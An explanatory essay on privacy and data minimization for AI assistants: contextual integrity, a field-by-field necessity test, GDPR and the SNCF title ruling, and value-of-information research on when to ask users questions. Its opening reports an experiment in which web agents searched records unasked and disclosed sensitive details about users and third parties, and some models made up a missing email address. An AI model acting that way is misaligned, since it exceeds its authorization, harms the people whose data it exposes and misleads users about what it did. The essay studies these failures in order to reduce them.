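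An agent in this position can leave the field blank, ask the user, or search for the information itself. The researchers tested six models on each of four tasks in one agent framework, and most of the same models in two others. Agents in all three frameworks searched, and many then submitted other information they had come across on the way. The paper reports an average unauthorized disclosure of about 37%. This figure is the average of two scores for completed tasks, not the share of runs that leaked something. The scores measure how much sensitive information the agent gave away about the user (36.2%) and about other people (38.6%). These other people included travel companions, relatives and job references, who had never dealt with the website.

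The job application needed an email address that was missing, and three of the models made one up in every run. They leaked nothing, but the applications failed. Inventing a fact about the user is also under-asking, and the user may not find out until no reply comes.

The agents probably should have asked, but the experiment does not test this directly, because the researchers assumed that the user would not step in. The closest comparison is a version in which the summary already contained the missing item, as it would if the user had answered a question. With the same pushy websites, the average share of runs that finished the task without unauthorized disclosure rose from 10.3% to 31.1%. When the websites were also neutral, it reached 83.3%, and the remaining failures did not involve privacy.

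One answer from the user would therefore have helped a lot but not solved the problem. In the travel booking, supplying the missing item made several models disclose more, apparently because they no longer had to deal with the gap and moved on to the optional fields. An agent needs to ask about the required item and leave the optional fields blank.

Cheong and colleagues argue that asking the user to approve the finished form comes too late, since by then the agent has opened the sensitive records and filled in the fields. If the agent asked as soon as it found that it lacked some information, the user could decide before then that a shop shouldn't have it, and abandon the form. The researchers instead tried telling agents to leave fields blank when the information was unavailable. This reduced disclosure in most of the tasks, but agents also completed fewer of them. Some put "N/A" in required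 fields, and the forms rejected it.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this experiment and may handle gaps better. But the incentive will remain for any agent that developers reward for finishing tasks and that can open more records than it needs.

### Unsettled norms and bad ones

Contextual integrity works best where people already agree on the norms, and for chatbots they often don't. *Trojan Horse*, a critique of the theory, cites Rule's argument that the theory is ambiguous and gives no determinate results. Suppose a companion chatbot asks about a user's sex life. The question might be normal from a therapist, acceptable from a close friend and outrageous from a company selling subscriptions, and the chatbot resembles all three.

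In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum starts from a familiar context, such as health care, and looks for ways a new practice departs from its norms. This gives a clear answer for a chatbot that advises on medicines, but the comparison has to cover the terms on which people share information as well as the topic. Patients answer a doctor's intimate questions partly because the doctor must keep the answers confidential. A company that wants its chatbot to ask what doctors ask should accept similar limits on what it does with the answers. For the companion chatbot, there may be no familiar context close enough to give a clear answer.

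Another objection is that established norms can be bad. Nissenbaum concedes that the theory as first stated is "inherently conservative", because it flags any departure from existing practice as a problem. She therefore treats the flag as a presumption against the new practice, which a defender can overcome by showing that the practice is morally better. The defender must consider its effects on harm, freedom, power and fairness, and then how well it serves the aims of the context. Her example is doctors reporting certain diseases to public health officials, which departs from strict confidentiality but supports the values of health care.

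The same reasoning can justify a question that custom would discourage. If pharmacies usually asked only women about pregnancy, an assistant that asked everyone for whom it could matter would break the norm, but it would protect a pregnant transgender man who would otherwise be missed. The reasoning can also show that a question everyone expects is unjustified. Few customers are surprised when a shoe shop asks for their birth date at sign-up, because shops have long done so, but the date doesn't help the shop sell shoes.

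Critics doubt that this is enough. According to *Trojan Horse*, Neil Richards calls contextual integrity a manipulable "theory of creepy", and Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte conclude that it would further marginalize vulnerable people. *Trojan Horse* adds that the theory's architects have yet to respond meaningfully to these critiques. Manipulation is a serious worry with chatbots because a few companies can change which questions hundreds of millions of people consider normal by asking them often.

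Nissenbaum judges norms by the aims of their context, so repetition alone cannot make a norm legitimate. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she also argues that consent is not enough, because people cannot understand everything relevant when they agree. She concludes that norms specific to each context should limit what websites may collect. But someone has to decide what a context is for, and she acknowledges that people often disagree about this. The shoe shop could reply that its purpose is personalized shopping, including birthday discounts.

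The theory is therefore better at catching clear mismatches, such as the employer's question about pregnancy, than at deciding close cases. It also permits questions that suit the setting but do not help the user. A pharmacy may properly ask about pregnancy when selling medicine, but the theory would also let it ask a customer who only wants a box of plasters. Protecting that customer requires a further test of whether the answer is necessary for the task.

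## Testing whether each piece of information is needed

A necessity test checks whether the assistant could do the task as well without a piece of information, or with a less revealing one. Each piece needs its own check because forms and scripts often mix necessary and unnecessary fields.

### Five steps

The assistant, or whoever writes its instructions, works through these steps for each field and stops as soon as the question turns out to be unnecessary.

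1. Name the task in the user's terms. "Tell her how long she has to return the shoes" is specific enough, but "serve the customer" is too vague to test anything against.
2. Write down at least two plausible values for the field, and what the assistant would say or do for each. If nothing differs, drop the field.
3. Check whether the user has already mentioned the fact, or whether the operator already holds it for the same purpose.
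4. Look for a substitute, such as an answer that covers every case, a coarser value, or a calculation that the user can do alone.
5. Ask for whatever is left.

The shoe shop's question about a birth date fails at step 2 because the customer has thirty days whatever her age. Step 2 covers actions as well as answers because some facts affect what the assistant does but not what it says. For example, an email address doesn't affect which train someone should catch, but the assistant needs it to send the ticket.

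The assistant can also apply step 2 in reverse to find questions it should ask but hadn't planned to. It starts from the answer it is about to give and looks for facts about the user that would make that answer wrong. For example, "Take ibuprofen" is wrong for someone who takes a blood thinner, has a stomach ulcer or is late in pregnancy.

### Substitutes for asking

A conditional answer is often the best substitute for asking, because the user gets help without having to disclose the information. If she writes back to say which case applies to her, she does so by choice.

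Five yes-or-no facts give thirty-two possible cases, too many to spell out. But many facts rule out an option whatever the other facts are, so the assistant can list them as exceptions, and five facts need only five short warnings. If the facts interact, as when a dose depends on weight, age and kidney function together, a list of exceptions won't work and the assistant should ask.

Specific names help the user recognize her own case. "If you take warfarin, apixaban or rivaroxaban" will be clear to more people than "if you take an anticoagulant", because the drug names are printed on the box.

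A less precise value reveals less about a person. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, advises developers in *Minimize the data collection* to store only the year of birth if that is all their application needs. An assistant often needs even less, such as whether someone is over 60 or which region they live in.

Sometimes the user can do the last step privately. If a housing grant has an income limit, the assistant can state the limit and explain what counts as income, and the user can compare the limit with her payslip. Leaving the last step to the user is a bad idea when a mistake would be dangerous. A parent working out a toddler's dose of paracetamol is better off telling the assistant the child's weight, which reveals very little, and letting it do the arithmetic.

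### A booking form, field by field

Suppose a woman without an account asks a railway's chat assistant for a return ticket to Lyon, leaving on Friday and coming back on Sunday. The railway emails its tickets, checks names against identity cards on board, and gives discounts to people under 26 or over 60. Its booking form has eight fields.

| Field | What the value would change | Less revealing substitute | Result |
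|---|---|---|---|
| Travel dates | Which trains to offer | Not needed, since she has given them | Already known |
| Full name | Whether the ticket matches her identity card | None | Ask |
| Email address | Where the ticket goes | None | Ask |
| Title (Mr or Ms) | The greeting in the email | A greeting without a title | Drop |
| Date of birth | The fare | Whether she is under 26 or over 60 | Ask for the age band |
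| Phone number | How she hears about a delay | Her email address | Drop |
| Home address | Nothing | Not needed | Drop |
| Disability | Whether staff meet her at the train | Whether she would like help getting on or off | Ask about the help |

Only the requests for her name and email address can stay as written. The assistant can replace the requests for her date of birth and disability with narrower questions. It could even avoid asking about age by quoting all the fares and letting her choose one, although choosing a discount would reveal her age band to the railway.

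The phone number is the hardest item to judge, because she may not see an email about a cancellation while she is standing on the platform. The assistant could offer text alerts and ask for her number only if she wants them. A yes-or-no test isn't enough for cases like this, because the decision depends on how much the information would help her and what she would give up by sharing it.

The results also depend on the task. If she were flying to the United States, security rules would require her date of birth and gender, so the assistant would have to ask for both.

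### The legal requirement

The GDPR's data minimization rule is in Article 5, *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, which requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the company's purposes. The word "adequate", which people tend to overlook, means that a company can also fall short by collecting too little. Article 25, *Data protection by design and by default*, requires companies to set up their systems to process, by default, only the data needed for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it.

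A company also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent. Another ground, in Article 6(1)(b), covers data the company needs to carry out a contract with the person, or to take steps the person requested before making one. Many of a booking assistant's questions would rest on that ground.

Article 9 is stricter about special categories of data, such as health data. Companies can't process this data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and needing it for a contract is not an exception. The passenger's answer to the railway's offer of help at the train can reveal a disability, so the railway would normally need her explicit consent to record it, even though it can't provide the help without knowing that she wants it.

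### The railway that required a title

SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required every customer to choose the title "Monsieur" or "Madame". An association called Mousse complained to the CNIL, which rejected the complaint in 2021, partly because addressing customers by title was accepted practice. Mousse took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which referred the legal questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. SNCF Connect defended the requirement there, and the CJEU gave its judgment, *Mousse contre Commission nationale de l’informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2025), in January.

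To rely on the contract, SNCF Connect had to show that the data were objectively indispensable to an integral part of the service. It was not enough for the data to be useful or mentioned in the contract. The Court accepted that selling a train ticket involves writing to the customer, for instance to send the ticket or warn of a change. But the company could write politely without knowing the customer's gender. It apparently already used neutral greetings, and a customer who picked the wrong title would have had the same journey.

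SNCF Connect offered another reason at the hearing. Its night trains have carriages reserved for people of the same gender, and staff who assist disabled passengers may need to know a passenger's gender. The CJEU replied that the company could ask the passengers who wanted those services, and that their needs did not justify asking everybody.

The company also relied on its legitimate interest in marketing, a separate ground under Article 6. The Court accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, but thought first and last names were enough to personalize a message. It refused to count social custom as evidence of necessity. *Do you really need my title?* (2025) explains that the company also could not rely on customers' right to object later, because that right has no bearing on whether the company needed the data.

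In July 2025 the Conseil d'État applied this reasoning in *Association Mousse* and annulled the CNIL's decision. According to the court's summary, *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, nothing in the file showed that leaving titles off tickets would make passengers harder to identify. The company could still greet customers as they expected by letting them give a title if they wished.

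### What the ruling means for a chatbot

The judges were considering a compulsory box on a form, so applying their reasoning to a conversation takes some inference. Their remark about the wrong title provides a useful shortcut. If the user could give a false answer and get exactly the same service, the assistant probably doesn't need the true one.

The argument about night trains is even weaker for a chatbot than it was for SNCF Connect. A fixed form shows everyone the same boxes unless someone programs it to branch, but an assistant can easily wait until a passenger chooses a night train before asking whether they would like a women's compartment. An operator therefore has little excuse for asking everyone a question that matters only to a few.

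The Court's view of custom also addresses a limitation of contextual integrity, which starts from what people in a setting already expect, even though they may expect requests for information that isn't needed. French customers were used to giving a title, but the practice still failed the necessity test because the railway could do without it.

*Do you really need my title?* infers from the judgment that a company could still include a title field if customers consented and could skip it without consequences. A conversation has no field to leave blank, so an assistant would have to tell the user that answering is optional.

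### The smallest set of answers that fixes a decision

Computer scientists have treated the necessity test as a search problem. Forms for loans, tax reductions and social care can have hundreds of fields, and *The Minimum Exposure Project* started from the observation that applicants could often fill in far fewer without changing the decision. The French researcher Nicolas Anciaux and his colleagues have worked on the problem since their 2012 paper, *Limiting Data Collection in Application Forms*.

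Suppose a city gives a free travel pass to anyone who is under 25 with an income below €12,000, has a dependent child, or has a recognized disability. An ordinary form collects all four facts from everyone. A 23-year-old mother with a low income and a disability qualifies in all three ways, but only needs to show that she has a child. Software programmed with the rules can look for the smallest set of answers that still gets her everything she is entitled to. Checking every combination becomes slow as the number of fields grows, since twenty fields have about a million subsets.

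Even a minimal set of answers can reveal more than it states. If the city knows that the software would rather disclose a dependent child than a disability, it can infer that an applicant who discloses a disability has no dependent child. The privacy-enhancing technology (PET) in *A new PET for Data Collection via Forms with Data Minimization* (Anciaux, Frittella and colleagues, 2023) must preserve every service the applicant is due, and the paper uses game theory to measure how much privacy she gains. *Data Minimization and Informed Consent in Administrative Forms* demonstrates a similar model on a real French welfare benefit.

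Those methods need explicit rules, but many decisions come from a trained prediction model. Tran and Fioretto (2023), in *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, define a core feature set for such a model. Once a person has disclosed the facts in this set, some decision *y* satisfies

Pr(model's decision = *y*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the facts she has not disclosed, and δ is the chance of error that the operator will tolerate. When δ is 0, no undisclosed fact could change the decision.

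Their example is a model that approves a loan if Job − 0.5 × Location + 0.5 × Income is at least 0, with every value scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The bank already knows each applicant's job. If an applicant's job scores 1, the other two values can lower her total by at most 1, so the bank can approve the loan without asking for either. If another applicant's job scores −0.9, his total could be anywhere from −1.9 to 0.1, so the bank asks for his location. His location scores 1, which brings his total to −1.4. Income could add at most 0.5, so the bank refuses the loan without asking what he earns.

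Tran and Fioretto's algorithm requests one fact at a time. It picks the fact expected to most reduce uncertainty about the decision, updates its estimates of the remaining facts, and stops when it has a core feature set. With simple linear models, this lost no accuracy compared with using every fact. With neural networks and δ at 0, people disclosed less than half of their sensitive facts, and on some datasets only about 10%. Raising δ to 0.1 cut disclosure to about 5%, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.005%.

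These savings rely on statistics about other people. When δ is above 0, the system partly guesses what an applicant would have said, and may guess worse for people who differ from the rest of the data. Tran and Fioretto leave unequal effects to future work. The method also takes the model's decision as the target, so it can't be used to judge whether a bank should use location at all. And it tries to minimize the number of sensitive facts revealed, treating a town and a diagnosis as equally sensitive.

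### The least revealing prompt

Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, applied the idea to chatbot prompts. For each prompt that contained personal details, they searched for the version that revealed the least but still produced an equally good answer. Software could keep each detail, generalize it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or replace it with a placeholder.

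The search first tested each detail separately and kept any that the model needed. Starting from the most heavily edited prompt, it then restored details step by step, trying more private versions first, until the answer passed a quality check. For everyday prompts, the researchers put the original details back into the answer, and another model compared it with the answer to the full prompt. For medical and legal exam questions, which had known answers, the model had to answer correctly five times in a row.

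The table shows what happened to the personal details for each of the nine models.

| Model | Everyday prompts: kept | Generalized | Removed | Exam questions: kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7% | 8.6% | 85.7% | 1.1% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.6% | 9.9% | 82.6% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.5% | 10.0% | 79.6% | 6.7% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 10.6% | 77.5% | 10.4% | 79.5% |
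| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 12.2% | 12.5% | 75.3% | 1.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.0% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 0.9% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 18.1% | 12.0% | 69.9% | 3.7% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep (32B) | 22.2% | 17.4% | 60.4% | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 69.7% | 11.0% | 19.3% | 56.2% | 32.1% |

Stronger models generally needed fewer of the details, though there were exceptions. All nine models are now old, and if the trend has continued, current models need even fewer. The exam figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used only questions that every model answered correctly, and some models may have seen those questions in training.

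Generalizing a detail protected it less than removing it. Using the edited text, other models recovered the originals of 6% to 15% of generalized details, depending on the dataset, compared with 3% to 8% of removed ones. So a coarser value is a good substitute only when the assistant needs some information from the field.

Zhou and colleagues then asked the models to decide, without any search, which details they could remove from a prompt. The models did this badly, tending to generalize details that they could have removed. On the medical questions, nearly all their choices revealed more than the minimum that the search had found for GPT-5. Carrying out step 2 literally is therefore safer than just asking a model whether it needs a fact. A developer can do this by generating the answer for several values of the field and comparing the results.

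### Where open conversation differs

The search for the least revealing prompt starts with the full prompt, because it compares the answer to each shorter prompt with the answer to the full one. An assistant deciding whether to ask a question doesn't yet have the user's reply. It can try out possible replies, but it may not think of the one that matters. The search also can't detect when an assistant has asked too little. If the user never mentioned that he takes warfarin, the answer to his full prompt is already dangerous, and the search will accept a shorter prompt that produces the same answer.

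The methods for forms and prediction models also assume a fixed list of fields and a decision with a few possible outcomes, and a conversation has neither. Kochar and colleagues' list of unsolved problems in data minimization for agents includes how to work out what data a task needs when the user describes it in ordinary language. The task can also change during the conversation. Someone who wants help with a résumé may mention that she is applying for jobs in Canada. Her right to work there then becomes relevant, because it affects which jobs she can take.

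An assistant can still use the general approach by asking one question at a time and stopping once no remaining fact would change the answer. It has to repeat the test whenever the task changes, and it can't be sure that it has asked for as little information as possible.

### Purposes broad enough to justify anything

A company can defeat this test at step 1 by stating a broad purpose. If the purpose is "improving our services" or "personalizing your experience", almost any fact becomes necessary. Kochar and colleagues see this as one of two main reasons minimization laws have had less effect than they should. The other is that companies treat a routine click on "I agree" as permission to collect whatever they like.

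European law puts some limits on this tactic. In *Principles of Data Protection*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains that a company must have specific, explicit purposes by the time it collects the data, so it cannot invent one afterwards. The CJEU also requires companies to assess separately each service in a contract that can be provided without the others, so a railway can't justify asking a day-trip passenger for information because it needs that information for night trains.

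Most American states still have no comprehensive privacy law, and the states that do have one define necessity differently. Virginia's law, in force since 2023, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses, so the company largely sets its own limit. California also starts from the company's purpose, but its regulations take into account what consumers would reasonably expect. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025 and applies to data processing from April 2026, is stricter. It limits collection to what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested, and sensitive data must be strictly necessary.

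Kochar and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents. An agent would process personal data only as needed for the task the user authorized. For any other processing, it would need the user's consent and evidence that she understood what she was agreeing to. One of their prototypes books a weekend trip. The airline needs the user's passport details, but the booking platform also signs her up for a newsletter. She didn't request the newsletter, so the agent doesn't need to ask her for any information for it.

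Consumer Reports' *Privacy and Data Minimization* takes the same position and rejects marketing and analytics as reasons to collect data that a product doesn't need. It adds the practical check that if a user declines to give a fact, the product should keep every function that can work without it.

Judging necessity by the task is difficult because, as Kochar and colleagues concede, task boundaries are hard to draw. Users sometimes describe a task too narrowly. The man with the sore knee asked for a painkiller and said nothing about checking his other medicines, but he surely wanted one that was safe for him. A task has to include what is needed to do it safely. Safety could also be used to justify unnecessary questions, so the assistant should be able to name a possible answer to its question that would change its advice.

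Other requests are too broad to show what information the assistant needs. "Help me get healthier" could justify questions about weight, drinking, sleep, sex and family history. The assistant should first ask what the user wants to work on, since naming a goal usually reveals less than answering questions about one's body. If the user says "sleep", the assistant can skip most of the other questions.

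Birthday discounts don't justify asking the shoe shop's customer for her date of birth, because she asked only about returning her shoes. If she later asks to join the discount scheme, the shop will need the day and month of her birth, but not the year.

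## Weighing the benefit of an answer against the cost of asking

The necessity test did not settle whether the railway should ask its passenger for a phone number. An assistant can decide cases like this by estimating whether the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. For a question *q*, it is

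VoI(*q*) = Σ Pr(*y*) × V(*y*) − V(now),

where *y* is a possible answer and Pr(*y*) is the probability of getting it. V(now) is the expected benefit of the best thing the assistant could do without asking. V(*y*) is the expected benefit of the best thing it could do after hearing *y*, and the sum covers all possible answers.

The idea dates from the 1950s and 1960s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites an early version by Schlaifer, who measured the benefit in money, and a later one by Howard, who defined the benefit as the most a person should pay to learn a fact.

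A question has no value if the assistant would do the same thing whatever the answer, as with the shoe shop's question about a birth date. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that act without being told to, states more fully that an answer has to change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its next actions.

But an assistant that uses information well can never expect to do worse by having more of it. Value of information is therefore never negative, and an assistant that considered nothing else would ask about everything that might help. The costs have to come off separately:

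Net value = VoI − effort − disclosure risk.

Effort is the user's time and annoyance. Disclosure risk is the expected harm from the answer leaking or from someone using it against her, so it depends on both the answer's content and where it goes. All three terms must be measured in the same units, which is the hardest part in practice.

### Choosing a painkiller

Suppose an adult in the United States asks which painkiller to take for a sore knee. People with chronic kidney disease should avoid ibuprofen, but according to Kidney Care UK, a patient charity, they can safely take a standard dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). The CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026) estimates that 14% of American adults have the disease.

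The other numbers are invented for illustration. Ibuprofen is worth 10 points to someone with healthy kidneys and −30 to someone with kidney disease, while paracetamol is worth 7 to everyone. Answering a question or reading a longer reply subtracts 0.5 points for effort, and telling the assistant about one's kidneys subtracts 1 point for the disclosure risk.

If the assistant recommends ibuprofen without asking about kidney disease, the expected score is 0.86 × 10 − 0.14 × 30 = 4.4. Paracetamol scores higher, at 7, so V(now) is 7. Suppose all users know whether they have kidney disease. By asking, the assistant can recommend ibuprofen to the 86% who benefit from it and paracetamol to the rest, which scores 0.86 × 10 + 0.14 × 7 = 9.6. The question is therefore worth 2.6 points, or 1.1 after subtracting effort and risk. A conditional answer ("ibuprofen, unless you have kidney disease") does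 better than asking, because it leads to the same choices without any disclosure.

The CDC reports that about 87% of adults with the disease don't know they have it. Only about 2% of users would say yes if asked whether they have it, and someone who says no still has a 12.4% chance of having it. With these scores, ibuprofen is the better choice only if that chance is below 7.5%. The assistant should therefore recommend paracetamol whatever the user says, so asking has no benefit.

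| Response | Score if everyone knew | Score if 87% of those affected don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend ibuprofen blind | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Recommend paracetamol blind | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Ask about kidney disease, then recommend | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Conditional answer | 9.1 | 4.6 |

The conditional answer does badly in the last column because people who don't know they have kidney disease take the ibuprofen. A safe default does better than both. The NHS's *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)* similarly suggests trying paracetamol first. The assistant could add the NHS's list of people whom ibuprofen may not suit, such as those with a stomach ulcer, asthma or a heart condition, in case he tries it later. Asking about his medicines would be more useful than asking about his kidneys, since he can read their names off the box.

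A question about age passes the necessity test but isn't worth asking under this calculation. The CDC puts the rate of kidney disease at 6% among adults under 45, so for them ibuprofen scores 7.6 and beats paracetamol. Knowing the user's age would therefore change the advice. But the gain is only 0.6 points for younger adults and nothing for older ones, so the average gain is less than the half point of effort it takes to answer.

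### Costs that grow as facts combine

Each fact in the painkiller example had a fixed cost. That is too simple when an assistant asks for several, because facts that are harmless separately can identify someone together. Krause and Horvitz (2010), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, built this into a model of personalized web search. They looked for the set of facts, *A*, with the highest score:

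Score(*A*) = U(*A*) − λ × C(*A*).

U(*A*) measures how much the facts reduce uncertainty about which web page the searcher wants. C(*A*) is the privacy cost, which combines the sensitivity of each fact with the chance that someone could identify the searcher. The weight λ converts privacy cost into units of benefit.

In this model, each new fact tends to help less than the one before, because the search engine already has a better idea of what the person wants. But each new fact also tends to add more privacy risk than the one before. Krause and Horvitz point out that learning someone's gender halves the number of people she could be, which hardly matters if there are a billion candidates but identifies her if there are two. For a chatbot, the fifth personal question in a conversation can therefore be harder to justify than the first, even if the fifth fact is no more sensitive, and a test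 that checks whether each fact is necessary on its own misses this.

Checking every combination of facts would take too long, so the search is greedy. It starts with the fact that raises the score most and keeps adding the next best one until no addition helps enough. It then removes any fact whose removal would raise the score, and repeats if necessary. Under the model's assumptions, the result is guaranteed to reach roughly a third of the best possible score, and it can score much higher.

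The researchers tried this on 247,684 searches by 9,523 volunteers, with 31 facts about each search or searcher. When privacy was ignored, the benefit leveled off at about 1.9 bits of reduced uncertainty after 14 facts. When privacy was counted, the method chose seven facts, including the searcher's age group and whether she had made the same search before, and still achieved about 1.4 bits. It picked occupation first but later dropped it, because occupation was too sensitive for what it added to the other facts. Using all the searcher's topic interests gave a negative score, probably because a full list of interests often identifies a person.

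To set λ, Krause and Horvitz surveyed 1,451 people. They asked how sensitive various facts were, how that changed with precision (a region versus a street address, an age band versus a birth date), and how much search would have to improve before people would share facts at each level of sensitivity. For each fact they were asked about, more than half of respondents said they would share it if that doubled search performance, though only 53% would say whether they had children. Krause and Horvitz combined the answers with the search data to get a λ of about 5.12.

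That number shouldn't be applied to chatbots. The researchers distributed the survey within Microsoft, which may explain why respondents were most sensitive about revealing whether they were at work when they searched. They also told respondents that the search engine would use the information for one search and then discard it. Chatbot providers often keep conversations for months, so people would presumably want more in return for sharing information with a chatbot.

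The assumption of diminishing returns can also fail. When a parent asks how many milliliters of liquid paracetamol to give a toddler, the assistant needs both the child's weight and the strength of the syrup. A greedy method that values one fact at a time might ask for neither, because neither is enough on its own to work out the dose.

### An agent that calculates whether to ask

Krause and Horvitz had a fixed list of facts and a large search log. A conversational agent usually has neither, so Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had the language model estimate the quantities itself. The method works as follows:

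1. The model lists what the user might want or need, with a probability for each possibility.
2. It considers several yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how likely each answer is.
3. For each answer, it re-estimates the probabilities and works out the best action.
4. It subtracts a fixed cost per question from each question's value of information.
5. It asks the question with the highest net value, or acts if no question has a positive one.

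The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real doctor-patient chats, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as a correct animal guess, so the agent kept asking about a disease for several rounds after a rule based on confidence alone would have stopped.

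The method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by as much as 1.36 points. The alternatives were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, and telling the model to ask when it needed to. The last gave inconsistent results, so an instruction to use good judgment is a poor substitute for the calculation.

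The method did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. In the combined animal and disease game, Gemini scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, asking nothing was the best policy and scored 0, but the agent still asked questions and scored −0.96. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may estimate better, but an agent that overestimates the value of its questions does the most harm when the user has the most to lose by answering.

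Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but someone still has to choose the cost of a question. That cost covers only the user's time and effort, so a question about HIV status would have the same cost as one about a preferred airline. The researchers say other cost functions would fit the same formula, and they warn in their ethics section that resolving ambiguity often means asking for sensitive facts such as medical symptoms. They call for strict data minimization and say users must be able to decline, but their experiments include neither safeguard.

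### Asking now for later use

So far, the benefit of an answer has come from the current task. Agents that serve the same person for months could also ask for facts they will need later, and researchers disagree about how much they should.

In *Ask Now, Use Later*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the case for asking more. They describe a user who avoids crowded or loud events but has never said so. While she is offline, her agent accepts an invitation to a crowded event, a mistake it could have avoided by asking about her preferences during an earlier task. Their benchmark, ATRBench, has 20 invented users with 284 such preferences. Each agent first helps a simulated user with everyday tasks and can ask questions along the way. It then handles new tasks alone, each of which depends on one hidden preference.

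Eight agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, got 15% to 24% of the later tasks right by default. They got 83% to 97% right when given the relevant preference, an improvement of at least 62 percentage points for every agent. Prompting the agents to ask about lasting preferences achieved at most 15.5% of that improvement.

Wu and colleagues also instructed the agents to ask one such question in every session. Seven of the eight did, but only 6% to 10% of their questions uncovered a hidden preference. A real user would have had to answer at least nine or ten questions for each useful one. The researchers' formula includes a cost of asking, but the score doesn't deduct anything for it.

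The benchmark also makes missing preferences look more important than they usually are. Wu and colleagues kept only preferences that a helpful agent would be unlikely to guess, and wrote later tasks in which the obvious choice was wrong. The 62-point difference therefore doesn't measure how often a real user's agent would make mistakes because it didn't know a preference. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent optimized for this kind of asking could become intrusive.

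Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, put a price on each question. They value a missing preference *m* by

PPV(*m*) = expected total gain from *m* over future tasks − C(*m*),

where PPV stands for prospective personalization value, and C(*m*) combines the effort of answering with the disclosure risk. In their example, asking about a user's preferred seat costs 0.15, and knowing it improves each flight booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current booking never asks, because it would lose 0.10 every time. Over four bookings the gain is 0.20, so asking once pays off.

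Active Preference Acquisition, a method based on this formula, was tested on simulated users with 27 attributes each. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth learning were worth it only because they could be reused in later tasks. The method learned 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for a method that counted only the benefit to the current task.

That contrast exaggerates the benefit. In the table below, the net score is the benefit to the user's tasks minus effort and disclosure risk. Over ten tasks, the new method's net score was only slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.06).

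| Policy over ten tasks | Questions per user | Task benefit | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| Value the current task only | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| Active Preference Acquisition | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| Ask what a language model thinks most important | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| Perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking for every fact improved task results but gave a lower net score than asking for none. Letting a language model judge which facts were most important also scored lower than asking for none. The facts it requested included all of Wang and colleagues' decoys, which looked personal but never affected a task.

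They then removed each cost from the method in turn. Without the cost of effort, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions, and its net score fell by 0.257. When the method ignored disclosure risk, the risk to users rose from 0.058 to 0.092, while the task benefit hardly changed. Counting the risk had therefore led the agent to ask questions that were less sensitive, at almost no loss to the user.

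The policy with perfect foresight, which knew every future task and answer, acquired only 44.9% of the preferences that depended on reuse, so the new method, which acquired 80.3%, asked too often. The perfect-foresight policy also never acquired a preference before the first task that used it. The researchers had programmed it to wait when waiting had no downside, so this shows that asking early was unnecessary but doesn't prove that it is harmful. An agent can wait to ask about seats until the user books a flight, when she can see why it is asking, and still count later flights as part of the benefit.

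This doesn't help when the agent first needs the fact while the user is unavailable, which is the situation Wu and colleagues have in mind. But the agent may be able to ask earlier, when she delegates the job. For example, an agent that will answer her invitations has good reason to ask what kinds of events she avoids.

### Future uses that could justify a question today

Purpose limitation and data minimization restrict this kind of planning. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, says that organizations must not collect personal data on the "off-chance" that it will be useful. But they may hold it for a foreseeable event that might never happen, if they can justify doing so. The ICO's example is an employer that records the blood groups of staff who do hazardous work, in case of an accident. Recording the blood groups of other staff would be excessive.

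By that standard, an agent that books a user's monthly work trips could ask about her seat preference today, because it will use the answer for bookings she has already asked it to make. An agent ordering her meals while she travels could ask about allergies, since waiting until the food arrives would be dangerous. A general assistant shouldn't ask for her income just because she might someday want a mortgage.

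Forecasts of what users will do are harder to classify. For example, Wang and colleagues' agent predicts that someone who has booked two conference hotels will probably book flights. An expected-value formula weights every possible future use by its probability, so many unlikely uses can together justify a question that burdens the user little, which is close to collecting information just in case. The experiment also gives little reason to trust such forecasts. When the researchers replaced the agent's predictions with equal weights for every type of task, its net score barely changed (6.760, compared with 6.755).

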